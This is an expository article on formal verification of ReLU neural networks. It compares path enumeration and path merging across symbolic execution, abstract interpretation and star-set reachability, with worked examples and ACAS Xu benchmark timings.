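# Path merging versus path enumeration in neural network verification

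## What counts as a path through a ReLU network?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in some set, not just the inputs tested. It borrows much from program verification, including the old problem that a program with many if-statements can run in many different ways. An analyser can follow each path through the code separately (path enumeration) or use one description to cover many paths (path merging). Enumeration leads to path explosion, where the number of paths multiplies with every further branch. Merging keeps the number of descriptions small, but each one is either harder to reason about or less exact.

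The same choice arises with networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU therefore behaves in one of two ways, and a network with thousands of them has an enormous number of combined behaviours. Verifiers differ mainly in how far they analyse these combinations separately rather than together.

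### The verification problem

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers without loops. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function. The layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b and applies the activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, each layer's activation function is either ReLU or the identity, which is usually used in the last layer. Each entry of a layer's output belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's input is the corresponding entry of Wx + b.

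A network small enough to work through by hand has one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1].

Suppose any output above 0.6 counts as a failure. The property to prove is then that y ≤ 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1.

Real properties have the same form. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) define the general problem as checking that every input in a given input set produces an output in a given output set. For an image classifier, the input set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel, and the output set might contain every output in which the correct label scores highest.

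Most verifiers look for a counterexample, meaning an allowed input with a forbidden output. The annual competition for these tools follows this convention. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that each specification describes the counterexamples, so a tool proves the property by showing that nothing satisfies the specification. For the small network, the query is whether any x in [−1, 1] gives y > 0.6, and the property holds if none does.

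Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. In practice, time often runs out. Because a wrong answer is more serious than no answer, the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, but deducts 150 for a wrong one.

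Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Ladner and colleagues concede that when a counterexample is almost exactly on the boundary of the property, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network.

### From neuron to branch

Nothing in the definition of a feed-forward network looks like an if-statement. But max(0, a) is the same function as "if a is positive then a, else 0", and Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, used this to translate whole networks into ordinary programs. The small network becomes:

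```
if x > 0:        h1 = x          else: h1 = 0
if x - 0.5 > 0:  h2 = x - 0.5    else: h2 = 0
return h1 - 2*h2
```

When a ReLU network is viewed as a program, each neuron is a branch, and a run takes one side of each branch. A neuron's phase is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. The activation pattern lists the phase of every neuron and is the network's counterpart of a program path. The path condition is the set of constraints on the network input x under which the program takes that path. With two neurons, there are four patterns to consider.

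| First neuron | Second neuron | Path condition within [−1, 1] | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x from −1 to 0 | y = 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x from 0 to 0.5 | y = x | 0.5 |
| active | active | x from 0.5 to 1 | y = 1 − x | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5: impossible | – | – |

The largest output is 0.5, reached at x = 0.5, so the property holds with 0.1 to spare.

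The pattern in the last row is infeasible because no input makes the second neuron active while the first is inactive. An analysis that separates the patterns has to keep each pattern's path conditions along with its formula. Without those conditions, this pattern's formula, y = 1 − 2x, would give 3 at x = −1 and falsely indicate a violation, even though the second neuron is inactive there.

At x = 0 and x = 0.5, a neuron's input is exactly zero. The translated program treats such a neuron as inactive, while Sälzer and Lange (2022) count it as active in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The output is the same because both phases give zero there, so neighbouring cases in the table can share endpoints.

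(The word "path" has a rival meaning. Gopinath and colleagues also use it for a chain of weighted connections from one input to one output. One activation pattern leaves many such chains open, and the slope of the output is the sum, over the open chains, of the product of their weights. With both neurons of the small network active, the chains contribute 1 and −2, which gives the slope −1 in the table.)

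### Why a fixed pattern makes the network affine

The small network is a straight line on each feasible case, and the same thing happens in any ReLU network. Take one hidden layer, with output W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies its input or replaces it with zero. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, does exactly this. The output becomes

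W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

an affine function of x, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Deeper networks repeat the step layer by layer, and a composition of affine functions is again affine.

The path condition simplifies in the same way. Every neuron's input is now an affine function of x, and the pattern requires it to be at least zero or at most zero, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality. If linear inequalities also define the input set, as they do for a box, the inputs that follow the pattern form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves the convexity for networks of any depth. Checking one pattern therefore means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

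In a deep network, the inequalities for a later layer depend on the phases chosen in the earlier layers. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) stress this in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, where they turn networks into decision structures. The boundary on which a first-layer neuron switches phase is a hyperplane, but a deeper neuron's boundary can bend wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron.

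A single activation pattern can still cover inputs that the network classifies differently. Gopinath and colleagues took a handwritten-digit classifier and an image of a 3, held the activation pattern fixed and let one pixel vary. A solver found a pixel that, when turned black, made the network classify the image as an 8.

### How many patterns there are

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N conceivable patterns, since each neuron has two phases. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives this as the reason why nobody can check them all one by one. But 2^N is an upper limit, and two separate effects make the actual number smaller.

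One of them is infeasibility. For a single hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs, with the hyperplanes in general position (no accidental coincidences), Hanin and Rolnick cite a classical formula in which the number of regions over the whole input space is the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n. Two neurons and one input give 1 + 2 = 3, the three feasible rows of the table. Eight neurons and two inputs give 1 + 8 + 28 = 37, against 256 conceivable patterns. A network of that size in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) has only sixteen regions. It is used to prove the stability of a control system, and in such networks many of the hyperplanes meet at the origin, so they are not in general position.

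The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick found that typical networks have far fewer. They trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count began near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, and changed little during training. A network with three layers of twenty neurons would have about 1,800 regions in such a slice, while its neurons have 2^60 possible on/off combinations, more than a billion billion.

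The count is small partly because the slice has only two dimensions. The theoretical bound on the average grows like N raised to the number of inputs, and it returns to 2^N once there are at least as many inputs as neurons. The digit images have 784 pixels and the network just mentioned has sixty neurons, so the theorem doesn't help a verifier that lets every pixel vary.

A small input set often helps. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole set is stable, so the verifier doesn't need to consider its active and inactive cases separately. Verifiers find such neurons by computing lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input. If the bounds lie on both sides of zero, the neuron counts as unstable. In the small network, the first neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1] and the second's over [−1.5, 0.5], so both are unstable. If x is restricted to [−1, 0.4], the second neuron is always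 inactive, which leaves two patterns. If x is restricted to [0.6, 1], both neurons are always active, which leaves one pattern.

The label "unstable" depends on the bounds the verifier has computed, so a neuron that never switches can be labeled unstable if those bounds are loose. Some combinations of phases can also be infeasible even when every neuron is unstable. On the full interval, both neurons of the small network are unstable, but one of their four patterns is impossible.

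*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) mentions a network with intermediate layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. The other 74 to 87 per cent are stable, so they don't add to the number of combinations. Even 800 unstable neurons allow 2^800 combinations, a number with 241 digits.

### How hard the exact question is

Deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues announced the result for ReLU networks in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in the proof.

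The original argument used the offending input as the certificate, without showing that some offending input always has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange repaired this by using the activation pattern as the certificate instead. Given the phase of every neuron, a linear program can check the rest, so the hard part is finding the right pattern. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

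The hardness proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause of three literals contains at least one true literal. In Bollig's version, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) represents a clause. It equals 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1 and the rest are 0 or 1. A negated variable enters as 1 − r. The network adds up the clause values, and the query requires the sum to equal the number of clauses, which is possible only if all the clauses can be true together. Because the inputs are real numbers, the query also requires ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 to equal zero for each variable, which happens only at r = 0 and r = 1. The phases of those two ReLUs then show whether the variable is true, so choosing the phases for every variable amounts to choosing a truth assignment.

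Verification remains hard even for very restricted architectures. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and a single output are enough for hardness. Their construction needs many inputs, because a network with one hidden layer and one input has at most N + 1 regions, and a verifier could visit them all. With more layers, a single input can be enough. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, provided that the number of layers can grow. The problem can be solved in polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity remains open for two or three.

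Users of a verifier usually hope to find that no counterexample exists. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), this is what complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify. Deciding it is coNP-complete, because it is the complement of an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a proof has to rule out counterexamples in every feasible pattern, and unless NP equals coNP, some true properties have no short proof. These are worst-case results, so some methods may still do well on the networks people actually build.

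### Separately or together

One way to check the small network is to take the three feasible cases separately. Each is a linear problem on an interval, and the maxima are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, all below 0.6. The analysis is exact, and if the property had failed, the case that violated it would have supplied a counterexample. Verifiers that do this for larger networks may store each case as a star set, which is a polytope with an affine map attached, and they need one for every feasible pattern they reach.

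The other way is to describe the cases together. An exact description keeps the either-or choice at each ReLU inside a single formula and leaves it to a solver. A simpler description is a set that contains all three line segments and some extra points. A relaxation, for example, produces such a set by enclosing each ReLU's graph between straight lines. One calculation on the set then covers every input, but the largest value in the set may be higher than any output the network produces. In this example, the proof succeeds only if the overestimate is at most 0.1.

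## When does symbolic execution merge paths, and what does it pay?

Programmers had to choose between merging and enumerating paths long before anyone verified neural networks. They have studied this choice most closely in symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers so that one run represents a whole class of inputs. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018) trace the technique to the mid-1970s in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*. Its main use is finding bugs, and Microsoft has run such tools around the clock on many of its applications since 2008.

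### States that fork

A symbolic execution tool keeps a set of states. Each state consists of a location (the next statement to execute), a path condition, and a symbolic store, which maps every program variable to a number or to an expression in the input symbols. An assignment changes the store. At an if-statement whose condition depends on the input, the tool forks the state into two copies, adding the condition to one copy's path condition and its negation to the other's. It then executes the copies independently. The tool uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula, to discard copies whose path conditions are impossible.

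On the small network, written as a program, the tool starts with x between −1 and 1. The first if-statement produces one state with x > 0 and h1 = x, and another with x ≤ 0 and h1 = 0. The second if-statement forks only the state with x > 0, because x ≤ 0 contradicts x > 0.5. Three states reach the end, one for each feasible pattern, and for each of them the tool uses the solver to check whether the output can exceed 0.6. When both neurons are active, for example, it can't, because 0.5 < x ≤ 1 and 1 − x > 0.6 can't both hold.

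Such queries are usually quick, since each is a plain list of conditions that must all hold, but there can be too many of them. *Exponential Analysis Speedup with State Merging*, from the documentation of the symbolic execution platform S2E, gives the example of a short function that reads a 16-bit value from a hardware register one bit at a time. Every bit causes a fork, so the function ends with 65,536 states.

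### Merging without loss

In 2012, Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues, in *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution*, worked out when a tool should undo such forks. Their first example is a program that sets x to 0 if x is negative and to 5 otherwise. If X stands for the original input, the two paths end in the states

(X < 0, [x = 0]) and (X ≥ 0, [x = 5]).

Both have arrived at the same location, so the tool can replace them with one:

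(true, [x = ite(X < 0, 0, 5)]).

The term ite(c, p, q) means "p if c holds, else q". In general, the merged path condition is the "or" of the two old ones, and each variable whose values differ gets an if-then-else term. Variables with equal values stay as they are. This merging is exact, meaning that the new state describes exactly the same behaviours as the old pair. *A Formal Semantics for Java Symbolic Evaluation using Large-Block Encoding* (2026), a technical report on a Java tool, proves that its merged description matches whichever branch the program takes. The merge procedure removes the differences between two branches one at a time, introducing a fresh variable for each.

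Exact merging at every if-statement turns the small network into a single state and a single query: is there an x in [−1, 1] with

ite(x > 0, x, 0) − 2·ite(x − 0.5 > 0, x − 0.5, 0) > 0.6?

The solver still returns "no", but it now has to sort out the combinations of the two conditions itself, including the impossible one that the forking tool had already discarded.

Kuznetsov and colleagues place precise analysis tools on a range between these two approaches. KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool, is at one end and keeps all paths separate. Bounded model checking is at the other end. It unrolls loops up to a limit and gives the solver a single formula for the whole program. Tools in between may merge paths only at the end of each function, or split the single formula into formulas for groups of paths. Kinder's lecture slides, *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Software Testing*, note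 that "Complexity does not disappear" but moves from the tool into the solver.

### Why a merge can cost more than it saves

Merging makes queries harder by adding "or" and if-then-else, which SMT solvers handle badly. It can also increase the number of queries. In the example above, x was a known number on each path, so a later test such as x < 3 needed only arithmetic. After the merge, x depends on the input, so the same test requires a solver query.

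Kuznetsov and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the Unix program echo, which prints its arguments and then starts a new line. If the first argument is "-n", it doesn't start the new line. Suppose there are N arguments of up to L characters each. The variable r stores whether to start the new line, arg is the number of the next argument to print, and i is the position inside that argument.

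The paths first split on whether the first argument is "-n". If it is, the program sets r = 0 and arg = 2. If not, r and arg are both 1. Merging here is a mistake because the printing loop keeps comparing arg with the number of arguments. This comparison is simple arithmetic in the separate states, but takes a solver query each time after the merge. The program also uses arg to look up characters in memory, so the solver must handle a memory access at an unknown position for every character printed. In the experiments, exploring all paths took significantly less time without this merge.

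A merge inside the printing loop has the opposite effect. An argument can end after any number of characters up to L, so each argument multiplies the number of states by L, giving about L^N states for N arguments. These states differ only in i, and the program never uses the old value of i again. Merging them therefore adds no overhead, and it leaves two states after the loop, the same number as before it.

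Another, less obvious opportunity to merge comes after the path without "-n" has printed its first argument. At that point, arg is 2 on both paths and only r differs. The program tests r once, just before it ends. Merging is worthwhile here because it halves the number of states for the whole printing loop and makes only that final query harder.

### The merge criterion

What decides all three cases is how often later branches depend on the variables that differ. Kuznetsov and colleagues turn this into a cost estimate, which they call query count estimation. Suppose a plain query takes one unit of time, and each of two states would cause Q_t further queries if left alone. Keeping them apart then costs 2·Q_t. A merged state causes the Q_t queries only once, but some of them, Q_ite in number, now contain a new if-then-else term and take ζ units each, where ζ is greater than 1. It also causes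 Q_add additional queries, for conditions that used to be plain arithmetic. Merging saves time if

Q_t − Q_ite + ζ·Q_ite + Q_add < 2·Q_t,

which simplifies to

(ζ − 1)·Q_ite + Q_add < Q_t.

The right-hand side is the work saved, since merging eliminates one of the two sets of queries. The left-hand side is the work added by harder queries and extra queries. When the two states are identical, the left-hand side is zero and merging halves the remaining work, so repeated merging can in principle save an exponential factor.

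Just after the first if-statement in the small network, each state still faces one query at the second if-statement and one output check on each of its branches, so Q_t is 3. The merged value h1 appears in the two output checks but not in the condition x − 0.5 > 0, so Q_ite is 2, and Q_add is 0. By the criterion, merging therefore reduces total solving time if 2(ζ − 1) < 3, which means that a query with an if-then-else term must take less than 2.5 times as long to solve. The state with x ≤ 0 actually needs only two queries, because one of its branches is impossible, and counting exactly lowers the limit to 2. The model ignores such differences. In a deep, fully connected network, nearly every later query depends on the merged value, so Q_ite is close to Q_t, Q_add is 0, and the criterion gives ζ < 2.

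The tool estimates these counts before it starts by walking through the program's possible continuations and counting the branches that depend on each variable. It assumes a fixed probability that a branch is feasible and a fixed limit on loop iterations. A variable is "hot" if making it symbolic would add more queries than a set fraction of Q_t. The tool merges two states only if every hot variable either has the same value in both or already depends on the input in at least one. For echo, with the fraction set to one half and simple values for the other settings, the estimates are 1.6 additional queries for arg, 1.32 for r and 2.92 in total. The threshold is therefore 1.46, which makes arg hot but not r, so the rule rejects the bad merge and accepts the good one.

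The prototype leaves out the Q_ite term and counts only additional queries. This shortcut is tolerable for ordinary programs, but for a ReLU it would omit all the extra solving work that merging causes. After a ReLU forks, its output is an expression in the input on the active side and zero on the inactive side. Because one of the two values is already symbolic, the prototype's rule always allows the merge. Applied to a network, the rule would merge every neuron and produce the monolithic formula without estimating how hard that formula is to solve.

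### What merging gained on real programs

Kuznetsov and colleagues built their merging method into KLEE and tested it on the COREUTILS, the standard Unix command-line tools. In one hour per tool, the merging version explored up to 11 orders of magnitude more paths than plain KLEE. It explored fewer paths on 14 tools and crashed on five.

The number of paths is an estimate, because counting the feasible paths inside a merged state takes as much work as exploring them separately. The researchers kept an exact count during calibration runs, fitted a curve to it and used the curve to convert a count that was easier to compute. The largest ratios therefore lie well beyond the range that was counted exactly. Completion times are firmer evidence. When both versions had to explore everything within two hours, plain KLEE ran out of time in most cases, and where both finished, the advantage of merging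 tended to grow with the size of the input. Merging gave no gain for the utility basename.

The successes and failures of merging fit the cost model fairly well. The sleep utility reads a list of numbers and adds them up, and merging keeps the number of states from growing exponentially with the length of the list. The sum becomes a complicated expression and some later queries are slow, but so few states remain that this hardly matters. In the tools where merging did worse, many queries were slower in the merged state, and they typically contained if-then-else terms or an "or" in the path condition. The prototype does not estimate the slowdown from either.

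Merging also restricts the order of exploration. To merge as much as possible, a tool has to wait at each point where branches meet until all the paths have arrived, which delays the search for bugs in new code. If one branch computes a hash of a long data packet and the other skips it, static merging, which waits in this way, cannot explore the code that follows until it has explored every path through the hash function. Dynamic merging lets the search strategy choose the next state. It keeps a short history of each state, and when one state resembles a recent ancestor of another, it runs the lagging state forward and tries to merge the two. It successfully merged 69 per cent of the states it ran forward.

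In incomplete runs, static merging covered fewer program statements than plain KLEE, while dynamic merging covered about as many. In exhaustive runs, dynamic merging was about 15 per cent slower on average than static merging. A verifier has to cover all the paths to prove a property, so it has less to gain from dynamic merging than a bug-finder does.

### How much to merge at once

Merging as much as possible is an older idea. In *State Joining and Splitting for the Symbolic Execution of Binaries*, Hansen, Schachte and Sondergaard (2009) observed that even simple programs can have trillions of paths, so they joined states while analysing unmodified Linux programs. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the method as merging all states at the same location, and report that total solving time rose on two of the three examples.

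*Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) introduced veritesting, which also merges without estimating the benefit, but only within limited stretches of code. The tool follows single paths until it meets a branch that depends on the input. It then looks ahead for code without system calls or other operations that are hard to express as formulas, merges all the paths through that code, and returns to single paths where that code ends. One test program counts the letter B in a string of 100 characters and fails if there are exactly 75. It has 2^100 paths. KLEE and three other tools, including one that uses the merging method of Kuznetsov and colleagues, did not find the failure within an hour. Veritesting found it and covered every path in 47 seconds.

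On 1,023 ordinary Linux programs, veritesting raised the average share of code covered in half an hour from 35 to 40 per cent and found 148 bugs instead of 76. Coverage improved for 446 programs and fell for 206. The solver's share of the running time rose from 19 to 63 per cent, which illustrates Kinder's point about complexity. Coverage also fell on three of the COREUTILS programs, where the formulas became so hard that the tool spent more than 90 per cent of its time in the solver and ran into timeouts.

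One remedy for complex merged formulas is to write them more compactly. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (Trabish and Shoham, 2023) gives the example of a function that counts the "a"s at the start of a string. Standard merging combines the paths that stop at a different letter after zero, one or two "a"s into an "or" of three conditions, with a nested if-then-else for the count. Because the three conditions have the same form, a single formula with a new variable k between 0 and 2 can replace them: the first k characters are all "a", and the next one is not. The nested if-then-else for the count can then be replaced by k.

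Solvers were slow on formulas of the form "for all positions up to k", so the researchers also wrote a special solving procedure. They compared their method with standard merging and plain KLEE on 146 functions and programs. On one library it was about seven times faster than standard merging on average, although the time for one function rose from 20 seconds to 554 because the special procedure could not solve nine queries. The new method finished 20 analyses that plain KLEE could not complete in an hour, while KLEE finished one that the new method could not. Among the analyses that hit the time limit, however, plain KLEE covered slightly more lines on average in three of the seven code collections. The new method and plain KLEE both found two new bugs that standard merging missed because it timed out. Trabish and Shoham conclude that the known trade-off between forking and merging remains.

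Recent tools mostly merge at points their designers chose by hand, using what they know about the programs. *SseRex* (2026) analyses smart contracts on the Solana blockchain, which begin by reading a list of accounts. It merges right after each pass of the loop that reads them, where the states differ least. For ten accounts with three yes-or-no fields each, this reduces the number of states by a factor of about 10^9. If the tool cannot identify a single loop of this kind, it switches merging off. *SymFC* (2026), a tool for Haskell, instead merges values at every symbolic branch, after grouping the parts they have in common. It does this because Haskell programs constantly take data structures apart by their shape, and without merging, each such step would run once per path.

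Merging only identical states would be the safest policy, but *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) points out that two states are seldom exactly the same, and that checking whether two expressions are equivalent itself takes a lot of computation. Al-Awwadi's master's thesis on when merging helps, *Symbolic Execution + Merging* (2025), found that merging generally did better than expected. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still calls constraint solving the primary bottleneck and says that merging does not entirely solve path explosion.

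### Merging that throws information away

All these methods keep every detail and leave the solver to handle the complexity. Abstract interpretation instead describes the possible values of the variables in a simple form chosen in advance, such as one interval per variable. Where two branches meet, it computes their join, the smallest description of that form that contains both. This merging is lossy because the join usually contains values that neither branch can produce.

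Mauborgne and Rival, in *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers*, show that merging paths can cause a false alarm even in a simple program. The program sets sgn to −1 if x is negative and to 1 otherwise, so dividing by sgn is safe. Interval analysis joins [−1, −1] and [1, 1] into [−1, 1], which contains 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. More elaborate convex shapes such as polyhedra do not help, because any convex set that contains −1 and 1 also contains 0. Keeping a list of separate intervals would solve the problem, but it would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

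On the small network, joining the branches gives h1 in [0, 1] and h2 in [0, 0.5], so the output h1 − 2·h2 lies between −1 and 1. Reaching the upper bound would require h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. No input produces both values, but the intervals do not exclude the combination. The analysis therefore fails to prove the property y ≤ 0.6, even though it is true. However, it takes little computation, only a few additions and comparisons, with no solver and no forks.

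Trace partitioning limits the loss by postponing the join. The analyser keeps separate descriptions according to how the program reached a point, such as which branch it took, how many times it went round a loop, or what value some variable had, and joins them after a chosen point. In the example with sgn, it needs to keep the two branches apart only until after the division. Each partitioning point at least doubles the work of the analysis while the parts stay separate, so the choice of where to begin and end matters a great deal. Mauborgne and Rival built the method into Astrée, an analyser for large safety-critical programs such as avionics software, and report that it was very important for proving the absence of run-time errors. *Trace Partitioning as an Optimization Problem* (Babu, Bardin and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of partitions as something to optimise, and its early prototype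 proved some properties that leading model checkers could not.

Partitioning alone would not make the proof for the small network succeed, though. Even on the path where both neurons are active, intervals allow h1 to be 1 and h2 to be 0, because they do not record that both values come from the same x. An analyser that also tracks linear relations gets y = 1 − x on this path, which gives the correct maximum of 0.5. So precision depends on both which paths the analyser groups and how it describes each group.

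Some tools for testing and bug-finding accept a loss of information too. *Forbench* (2026), a tool for testing hardware designs, lets the engineer write a condition meant to cover many states. It checks that the condition covers each state, then replaces them all with one abstract state. *Taming the Hydra* (Saumya, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) removes branches that take a lot of computation to analyze before symbolic execution. This transformation preserves every failure but can add false ones, which a further step must detect.

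An analyser can also combine exact and lossy merging, and then the order matters. *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) describes a program's behaviour by rules that pair a condition with a resulting state. When there are too many rules, the analysis merges some of them into one rule with a broader result. The paper warns against doing this too early, because one more iteration might bring many of the rules to the same result, and they could then be merged without losing anything.

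Exact merging gives the right answer, but the solver may not finish before the time limit. Lossy merging quickly produces a bound that is safe to rely on, but it loses precision, so the bound may be too loose to prove a true property.

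## What does it cost to check a network one path at a time?

A verifier that never merges paths solves only linear programs, so its total work is the number of feasible activation patterns multiplied by the work on each. Geometric path enumeration works this way. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2019) supplied the data structure that made it practical. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran et al., 2020) made it faster, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, without changing which paths it explores.

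### Star sets

The method runs the network on a whole set of inputs instead of a single one. It stores the set as a star set, which consists of a vector c, a matrix G and a polytope P, and contains the points

z = c + G·t, for every t in P.

Here t is a vector of parameters, and P is a list of linear inequalities on them. At the start, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P describes the input set, so t is the network's input. In every later layer, t is still the network's input, c + G·t gives the current values of the neurons as a function of it, and P describes the inputs that the set covers. In symbolic execution terms, c and G are the symbolic store and P is the path condition.

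An affine layer turns z into Wz + b. The new star has the vector Wc + b, the matrix WG and the same P, so the step takes only matrix arithmetic. Cutting the set with a half-space is just as simple. To keep only the points with a·z ≤ e, the tool substitutes c + G·t for z and adds the inequality

(aG)·t ≤ e − a·c

to P, leaving c and G alone. Both operations are exact.

A plain polytope, stored as inequalities on the neuron values, is also easy to cut. But there is no known efficient way to apply a general affine map to it in high dimensions, and tools that did so had to convert between inequalities and corner points. On the aircraft networks described below, Tran and colleagues' tool was on average more than 70 times faster than a predecessor that used plain polytopes.

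### From one star to three

The tool keeps a list of stars still to be processed. It takes one, applies the next affine layer and goes through that layer's neurons in turn. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest input the neuron can receive from this star. If the input is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If it is never positive, the tool sets that coordinate to zero, which is also an affine map. If both signs occur, the tool splits the star at zero, sets the coordinate to zero in the negative part and puts both parts on the list. Once a star has passed the last layer, the tool solves one more linear program to check whether the star contains a forbidden output. If it does, the search ends with a counterexample. If the list empties without one, the property holds.

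For the small network, the first star has c = 0, G = 1 and −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. The hidden layer computes x and x − 0.5, so c becomes (0, −0.5) and G becomes the column (1, 1). The first neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the tool cuts the star at t = 0.

In the part with t ≤ 0, the first coordinate becomes zero. The second neuron's input lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so its coordinate becomes zero too, without a cut. In the part with t ≥ 0, the second neuron's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the tool cuts again at t = 0.5. The output layer then turns the three stars into the line segments y = 0, y = t and y = 1 − t. None of them contains a point with y > 0.6, which proves the property. The tool never produces the infeasible fourth pattern, because it cuts a star only when both parts contain points.

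The whole proof takes nine linear programs, six to find the signs of the neurons and three for the final tests. A star's linear programs have only as many variables as the network has inputs, and each cut adds one inequality. These programs are small, but there can be a huge number of them, because in the worst case every neuron doubles the number of stars.

### Fewer linear programs for the same paths

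In his slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) recalls that the tool at first spent most of its time making unnecessary copies of sets. After he and his colleagues fixed that, it spent most of its time solving linear programs to compute the neurons' bounds, so most of their optimisations avoid solving them.

One of them stores a sample with each star: an input that the star contains, along with the neuron values it produces. Suppose the sample for the small network is x = 0.8. Its value at the first neuron is 0.8, so the neuron's input can be positive, and the tool only has to find the minimum. The minimum is −1, so the tool splits the star in two. The positive part keeps the sample, and the negative part gets the point where the minimum occurred, x = −1. At the second neuron, the two samples give 0.3 and −1.5, so each part again needs one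 linear program instead of two. In total, finding the signs takes three linear programs rather than six.

A zonotope can sometimes let the tool check a neuron without solving any linear programs. A zonotope is a star whose polytope is a box, with one interval for each parameter. To find a neuron's largest value over a box, the tool sets each parameter to whichever end of its interval contributes more, then adds up the contributions. The tool keeps a zonotope around every star, with the same c and G. If the neuron's input has only one sign on the zonotope, it has only that sign on the star. Otherwise the tool uses linear programming, because the zonotope may contain points that the star does not.

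A box that has been cut at an angle is no longer a box, so the first version ignored the cuts. In the small network, the part with t ≤ 0 would keep the box [−1, 1], and the second neuron's input would seem to reach 0.5. The improved version shrinks the box as far as the latest inequality allows. Here the box becomes [−1, 0], which keeps the second neuron's input at or below −0.5, so the tool can skip that linear program. Two of the original six linear programs remain. Shrinking the box with all the inequalities at once would be more precise, but it takes two linear programs for every input and was slower overall on the aircraft networks.

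The zonotope is a merged description. When the tool reaches a neuron, the current star still covers all the paths that continue from there, and one sum over the box can determine the neuron's phase on all of them. So lossy merging helps even a tool that enumerates every path, by finding neurons where the paths don't split, though the final verdict still comes from the exact stars.

The tool similarly saves work by bounding all the neurons of a layer as soon as it enters the layer. A neuron that is stable on a star is also stable on every part of it, so one calculation can replace a separate one for each part. But the tool has to repeat the calculation on the parts for neurons that turn out to be unstable.

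The order in which a tool processes its list of stars also matters. Tran and colleagues take all the stars through one layer before starting the next (breadth-first), whereas Bak and colleagues follow one star to the output before returning to the others (depth-first). The order hardly changes the time it takes to prove a true property, since the tool has to visit every path. But depth-first search needs less memory for the list, and if there is a counterexample, it often finds it early.

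### The aircraft networks

Bak and colleagues measured this on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had compressed a two-gigabyte lookup table into 45 neural networks. Each has five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers of fifty. The compression isn't exact, so somebody has to check that the networks still behave properly. Property 3, for example, requires the system to command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

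These times are for property 3 on one of the networks, where the property holds. Each row adds one change to the row above, and the paths are the same in every row.

| Version | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first, copying the star to test each sign | 534 |
| Depth-first | 533 |
| Minimum and maximum instead of copies | 233 |
| Concrete sample | 116 |
| Zonotope | 65 |
| Bounds for the whole layer at once | 50 |
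| Shrinking the zonotope | 43 |
| Twelve threads | 9 |

Depth-first search made no difference here, but on another network, where property 2 is false, it found a counterexample in 0.7 seconds while breadth-first search ran out of time after ten minutes.

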